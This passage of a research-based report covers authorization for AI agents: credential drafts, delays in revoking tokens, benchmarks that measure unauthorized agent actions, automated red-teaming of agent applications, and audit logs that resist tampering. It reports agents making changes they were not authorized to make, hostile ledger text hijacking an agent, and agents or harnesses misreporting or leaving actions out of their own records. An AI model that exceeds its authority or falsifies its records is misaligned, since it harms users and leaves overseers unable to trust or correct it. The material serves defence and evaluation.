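| Standing at the IETF | Individual draft | Individual draft, "early" and "exploratory" |
| Expires | March 29, 2027 | February 4, 2027 |
| Agent acting for a user | Included | Left to other standards |
| Protection against a stolen credential | A signature with the agent's key | None yet for the grant |

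Neither draft is an adopted standard. Most of WAG's sections are placeholders, and Carleton's draft still lists the lack of protection against stolen grants as an open issue. It also disclaims any connection with a shipped product. Within months, however, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* that Anthropic now supports WAG in a public beta of Claude Tag and a private beta of Claude Managed Agents.

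Datadog and PostHog accept WAG grants in their MCP servers, and CVS Health uses them to connect agents to internal servers. Pogorelec attributes the IETF proposal to engineers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Ping Identity and Defakto. This early support is promising, but it doesn't show how well the method withstands attacks.

### Keys in hardware and approvals by passkey

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design published in November 2026, would keep the agent's keys where nobody can copy them. It adapts passkeys, which let people log in without a password. Each website has its own key, often stored in secure hardware, and the browser determines which site a key is for, so a fake bank site can't use the real bank's key even if it fools the user. But every login requires a gesture from a person, so an agent can't use passkeys by itself.

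In Ganesan's design, a program called the authenticator runs outside the agent's sandbox and creates one key for each pair of agent and service. It uses security hardware such as a laptop's built-in chip. The harness takes over the browser's role and reads the service's address from the actual connection. A hijacked agent therefore can't obtain a signature for one site by claiming to be connected to another.

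A person sets the agent's limits by signing a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and an expiry date. The authenticator checks the mandate before every signature. A sub-agent needs its own mandate, which can't be broader or last longer than the parent agent's.

Suppose the mandate lets an agent edit a software package but requires approval to publish it:

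1. The agent asks to publish a new version.
2. The authenticator sends a summary of that action to the developer's phone.
3. The developer approves with a passkey, which signs a digest of a record containing the action, the service and a one-time challenge.
4. The service checks the signature, the mandate and the challenge. It then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

The approval covers one action, and an attacker can't reuse it because the challenge works only once. But the token in the last step relies on DPoP, which doesn't cover a request's body, so the service still has to compare the package it receives with the one the developer approved. The record must contain enough detail for that comparison.

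A service can also set requirements for the hardware that protects an agent's keys. Ganesan defines four levels of protection, from keys held in ordinary software to keys in a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code. A package registry could accept routine requests at a low level but require dedicated hardware and human approval for publishing.

Ganesan published the design before anyone had built a full implementation, so its speed, usability and security have not been measured. Ganesan expects it would have blocked three of the five credential incidents from 2025 and 2026 and contained the other two, but these are judgments based on incident reports. The passkey proves who approved an action, but that person may not have read the summary. If people get enough approval requests, they might approve them as readily as Claude Code's testers approved dangerous commands.

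### What has to stop when a task is revoked

Stopping an agent and withdrawing its authority are separate operations, as OpenAI's guide emphasizes. Ending a task may not invalidate a token that another service already holds, and revoking a token doesn't stop work already in progress. An operator who needs to end both has to follow the authority through every system that received part of it:

1. **Stop new tokens.** The issuer first marks the task or agent as revoked. If it started with the old tokens instead, the agent could replace each one as it stopped working.
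2. **End sessions and sub-agents.** The operator ends the agent's sessions and those of every agent it started. Sub-agents may hold tokens of their own, which the issuer also has to revoke.
3. **Cancel queued work.** Each system that holds a waiting job has to remove it or refuse it when it runs, as with Zhu and Wang's fences.
4. **Tell downstream services.** Each service that accepts the tokens has to learn that they are no longer valid. OpenAI also advises checking that earlier access and delegated work have actually ended.

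Revoking a credential is less disruptive when each task has its own token, because the operator can stop the task that went wrong without stopping the others. If fifty agents share a key, revoking it stops all fifty. This is why OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority affected.

AAuth specifies much of the fourth step. When an agent's provider revokes its token, the person server must reject further requests with that token and should revoke the other tokens it issued to the agent. The server records the revocation before notifying other services, and reports success only after every notification attempt has ended.

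Some of those attempts may have failed, for example because a service doesn't support revocation or is offline. Authorization servers report these failures to the person server, but the agent's provider receives only an empty success reply. The provider therefore can't take that reply as proof that every service has blocked the agent.

If an administrator revoked an agent at the company's identity provider, the Agent Authenticator would receive a signal and destroy the agent's keys. It would also destroy a credential if the credential's mandate expired or the machine failed a security check.

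### How a token outlives its task

Most services verify a token by checking its signature and expiry time, without contacting the issuer. That is fast and works during an outage, but the service won't know about a revocation until someone tells it. Suppose an agent asks an outside reporting service to prepare a file from a company's ledger, and the reporting service receives its own ten-minute bearer token:

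| Minute | Event | Does the ledger accept the token? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The issuer gives the reporting service its token | Yes |
| 3 | The operator stops the agent's task | Yes |
| 4 | The reporting service reads more of the ledger | Yes |
| 5 | The operator revokes the token at the issuer | Yes, because the ledger doesn't know yet |
| 7 | The revocation reaches the ledger | No |
| 10 | The token expires | No |

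The reporting service can read the ledger for four minutes after the operator stops the task, or for seven if the revocation never arrives. Neither limit applies to data it has already copied. Tying the token to a key wouldn't help, because the reporting service, as the rightful holder, would have the key.

Stopping the model quickly doesn't close this gap. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* from November 2026, OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. In the example, the model would stop producing output before minute 4, but the token would still work. The report gives no corresponding time limit for tokens or for jobs that other systems have accepted.

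If a service receives no revocation notice, a token works until it expires. Under AAuth, tokens that a person server or authorization server issues for access to a service last up to one hour. In the simplest mode, which is the easiest to adopt in place of API keys, the agent presents its own token directly. The provider can't notify the service if it revokes that token, so Hardt recommends a maximum lifetime of 24 hours. A revoked token can therefore stay usable longest in this mode, unless the service blocks the agent itself.

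WAG has no signal for retiring an agent. The platform stops signing grants for it, and the agent keeps its access until its last grant and any token obtained with that grant have expired. The grant in Carleton's example lasts five minutes. If the service issued one-hour tokens, an agent could exchange its last grant just before it expired and keep working for almost 65 minutes. Pogorelec quotes Anthropic as saying that access under WAG "can easily be revoked". The platform can cut off one agent without affecting the others, but under the August draft the cutoff may not be immediate.

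On one route, Claude Tag adds the agent's credentials to requests at the edge of its network, as a credential broker does, so removing a credential there should stop new requests on that route at once. Tokens that other services hold may still work after that, just as a reservation for a single action can remain valid after its approval ends.

Hardt advises operators who need to end access immediately to issue shorter-lived tokens instead of counting on every revocation to arrive. But an agent that works for an hour on one-minute tokens needs about sixty of them, and an outage at the issuer would stop it within a minute. Carleton therefore recommends making grants as short-lived as the system's availability allows.

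## Testing whether a boundary holds and recording what crossed it

When an operator revokes a token, the issuer's reply doesn't show whether every service has stopped accepting it. The operator can test each service by sending it a request with the revoked token and checking whether it acts on the request. Other boundaries need similar tests, and once the agent is in use, the operator also needs records of what crossed them.

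### One score can hide three questions

A test can check whether an agent finished its task, resisted manipulation, and took only authorized actions. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) uses three common measures: the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed during an attack, and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. None of them counts unauthorized actions an agent takes when it is not under attack.

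*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures such actions in 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized. A program compares the agent's changes with the list and separately checks whether the agent did what the user asked. If the user asks for a reply to a customer and the agent sends it but also comments on an internal ticket, the agent has finished the task but exceeded its authority.

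Eleven models met the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorized change. The 12.8% is inflated because the benchmark automatically counts the goal as met for ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On the other tasks, the rate was 4.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met about 88% of goals, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of all its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

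Santos-Grueiro showed that an established benchmark can give full credit for unauthorized work. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. Santos-Grueiro took three of its retail tasks (changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order) and kept the original tools and scorer. The only additions were an approval that the account's owner could withdraw and a tool for checking its status. The five models from the service study each ran every task under five conditions:

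| Condition | Runs | Full credit from the official scorer | Unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval stays valid, no check by the service | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Approval stays valid, service checks it | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Owner withdraws approval just before the change, no check | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Owner withdraws approval just before the change, service checks it | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent learns of the withdrawal when it checks the status, no check by the service | 12 | 0 | 0 |

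The last row has only 12 runs because Qwen never checked the status, so the withdrawal never took place in its runs.

The official scorer only checks whether the final database matches the expected one. It therefore gave full credit to all 13 runs that made an unauthorized change, and none to the 12 in which the agent learned of the withdrawal and correctly left the account alone. Tuning an agent to this score would reward the wrong behavior. τ-bench's original tasks had no such approvals, so this isn't a flaw in them. Three tasks are too few to estimate how often agents act without authority. When a withdrawal came just before the change, the agent had no chance to notice it.

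The simplest remedy is to report authorization separately from task success. Santos-Grueiro uses separate labels for an authorized completion, an unauthorized change, a safe failure to complete the task and a breakdown of the test equipment.

A test should also expose agents that refuse everything. *SudoBench* (2026) pairs a request the agent should carry out with one it should refuse, and gives credit only if the agent handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. A refusal can still earn credit for the wrong reason, for example if the agent makes no tool call but tells the user it has done the job.

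### GreyZone's attacks on working applications

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated red-teaming services by having them attack ten open-source agent applications, including a coding agent, an email assistant, a trading agent, an online shop, a banking assistant and a tool for managing computer clusters. Other developers had written the applications, so they came with their own interfaces, permissions and workflows.

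The researchers ran each application on their own server and replaced some outside services with simulations, such as an emulated Gmail and a simulated trading account. Before every attempt, they restored a saved copy of the application's data so that one attack couldn't affect the next.

Each of the 46 scenarios specifies a security policy, how the attacker may interact with the application, and the violation the attacker should try to cause. After the attack, a program inspects the application's records and data for that violation. In one shop scenario, it looks for payments newly marked as refunded during a task that didn't authorize refunds. A partial leak counts as a violation, but an agent's statement that it leaked a secret doesn't, and neither does a payment that still awaits the user's confirmation.

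| Red-teaming service | Runs with a verified violation, of 138 | Scenarios with at least one violation, of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 (25.4%) | 15 |
| Dreadnode | 35 (25.4%) | 15 |
| Promptfoo | 35 (25.4%) | 14 |
| DeepTeam | 29 (21.0%) | 12 |

Together, the services caused violations in 18 scenarios. In four of these, only one service caused a violation, and it did so in one of its three attempts, so an operator who ran one service once could easily have missed them. Repeating tests is cheap, since the researchers estimate that a PyRIT run used at most two cents' worth of tokens.

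No service succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios for the banking, smart-home and cluster applications. Zhou and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that those agents are secure. Each attempt allowed at most ten messages or one planted text, and a more persistent attacker might have succeeded.

The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini in eight applications and Claude Haiku 4.5 in two. Both are far behind current models, so the success rates are weak evidence about agents that use newer ones.

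A failed attack also doesn't show whether the model ignored the hostile text or the software blocked the call. To test the software alone, a tester can insert the attacker's call directly, as Muruaga did with APC.

### Five changes to test

A boundary may work while every approval and token is valid but fail when one of them changes. Each test below therefore changes one thing after the agent prepares an action and before that action takes effect.

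| What changes | Test | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The owner withdraws it after the agent has prepared the action | The service makes the change anyway |
| Target | The approval covers ticket 42, but the request names ticket 99 | Ticket 99 changes |
| Session | The operator pauses a session, removes a permission and resumes it | The session can still use the permission, or repeats an action it had already finished |
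| Child process | The agent starts another program, and the operator later cancels the run | The program reaches an address that is closed to the agent, or causes an effect after the cancellation |
| Token | The token expires, or the harness renews it after the task has lost a permission | The service accepts the expired token, or the renewed one restores the lost permission |

The tester has to look for these effects in the service's own data, because the agent may report a refusal that came after the action had taken effect. Khan tested six agent frameworks this way. Each test tool logged its action at the moment it took effect, which showed whether the action came too early, too late or twice.

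Khan's results also show why an approval test should include a second action running in parallel. Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause held back only one branch of the work. The parallel action took effect before anyone had answered, so clicking "reject" afterward couldn't prevent it.

In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 694 actions that depended on the approval or belonged to a later step ran. Khan acknowledges that this may not be a bug, since the developers may have wanted parallel work to continue. But someone who reads that the framework "pauses" would probably expect everything to stop.

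When resuming after an approval pause, the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph restarted the interrupted step from the beginning, so an action that had run before the approval request ran again. If that action were a payment, the customer could pay twice. The other three frameworks with approval pauses avoided this by saving completed work.

Every test also needs a fully authorized version of the request, because every request to an offline service fails. If the authorized request succeeds and the altered one fails, the boundary probably caused the failure.

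### What a useful record contains

Tests cover situations that someone thought to try. For everything else, an investigator depends on the records, which have to show who was responsible as well as what happened. Silverlock's Agent Activity Log collects events from the credential broker, the service that decides on access, the harness, the Trust Ratchet's shared store and the network controls. In the example of the nightly accounts agent, hostile text in a ledger led the agent to request a support case, which the harness refused. A record of that refusal could contain:

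| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Person | The finance manager on whose authority the task runs |
| Agent | The accounts agent |
| Task | Tonight's run, with the template it started from |
| Action | Create a support case |
| Target | The payment processor's support service |
| Decision | Refused by the harness, because the task had lost access to vendor support |
| Outcome | Nothing sent |

Silverlock also recommends that each record show whether an action read, created, changed or deleted data, and how much. Reading ten thousand customer records poses a different problem from changing them. A shared identifier links the events of one task, so an investigator can look up everything an agent did or everything agents did for a particular person.

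An action's details matter in an audit log too. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a set of draft rules that an IETF working group has since adopted under a new name. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the current draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields could show that the agent sent an email but not that it went to a journalist.

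Zhao also notes that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging but doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. The logging requirement applies from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### Why the agent shouldn't write its own record

Text that persuades an agent to leak a file can also persuade it to report that nothing happened. Silverlock therefore lets the model's account supplement the events recorded at enforcement points but never replace them.

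Records from the harness are better, but they can also be wrong. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness alone wrote the record in all of them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left out some of the model's requests in 19 of 28 runs without any tampering. It had refused those requests, for instance because the model made several at once, and recorded neither the requests nor the refusals.

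Comparing each record with a second log, kept outside the harness, detected alterations much better than careful reading did. To test careful reading, the researchers altered 115 records in one place each. A panel of people identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. One AI model identified 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparison with the second log found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

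Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, so far only a design, could supply such a second log for any action that needs a credential. The authenticator, which runs outside the agent's sandbox, has to sign each of these actions, and it would write a record whenever it signs or refuses one. It signs the records with a separate key that the agent can't use, and links them in a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar chain, which can be written as:

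*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the content of record number *n*, H is the method for computing a digest, and *h*ₙ is the resulting digest. Each digest depends on the one before, so changing record 5 alters its digest and breaks the link to record 6. Someone with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain, so another party needs a copy of the latest digest. In Ganesan's design, every signed request carries that digest to the receiving service, and the authenticator also registers it with an outside log from time to time. An administrator could still switch the authenticator off, but the absence of its regular signed "heartbeat" would reveal the gap.

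A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never written to the log. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its record in 28 runs, and the chain passed verification every time. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a request sign a receipt for it, so that a compromised agent can't forge its own history, but this requires the service to cooperate.

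Zhao uses a constructed example to show how separate records work together. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its policy requires each email with an attachment to match an earlier approval that names the recipient and contains the attachment's digest. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log.

- One email appears in all three logs with matching details, so it followed the policy.
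- For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat, but the server's complete log contains no approval. This one email disproves the firm's claim.
- For a third, the server has lost its log for that hour. Nobody can tell whether an approval existed.
- The gateway shows a fourth email that is missing from the agent's signed log. The log's signatures are valid, but a person may have sent the email from the same account.

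One email was enough to disprove the claim. To confirm it, the firm would have to match every email in the gateway's log to an approval and show that no email could bypass the gateway.

### What the records miss and what they expose

Encryption limits what the network controls can record. They can log that the agent contacted a file-sharing service and how much data it sent, but usually not which file. The harness can record the file's name if the agent sent it with one of the harness's tools. If the agent started a program that opened its own encrypted connection, the network log may be the only record. If that connection bypassed the network controls, there may be no record at all.

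Actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, also bypass Ganesan's authenticator. The harness can report them, but the log labels those entries as the harness's own report. Logging systems also fail, so Silverlock advises operators to state where coverage is missing. Comparing logs can reveal some of these gaps. For example, a network connection with no matching tool call may come from a program that the harness doesn't supervise.

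More detailed logs also expose more private information. An agent's records may reveal a customer's illness or an employee's salary, and a log of everything done for one person can be used to monitor that person. Silverlock argues that useful logging doesn't require keeping every prompt and response, and recommends storing little sensitive content, restricting access and setting a retention period. In the email example, a digest can confirm which attachment the agent sent, so the log doesn't need to store the attachment.

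The system in *aiAuthZ* makes old content unreadable after a set period but keeps the digests and decisions, so anyone with access can still verify the chain. The remaining entries can be sensitive too. A record that an employee asked an agent to contact a cancer clinic reveals a great deal, even without the text of the message.
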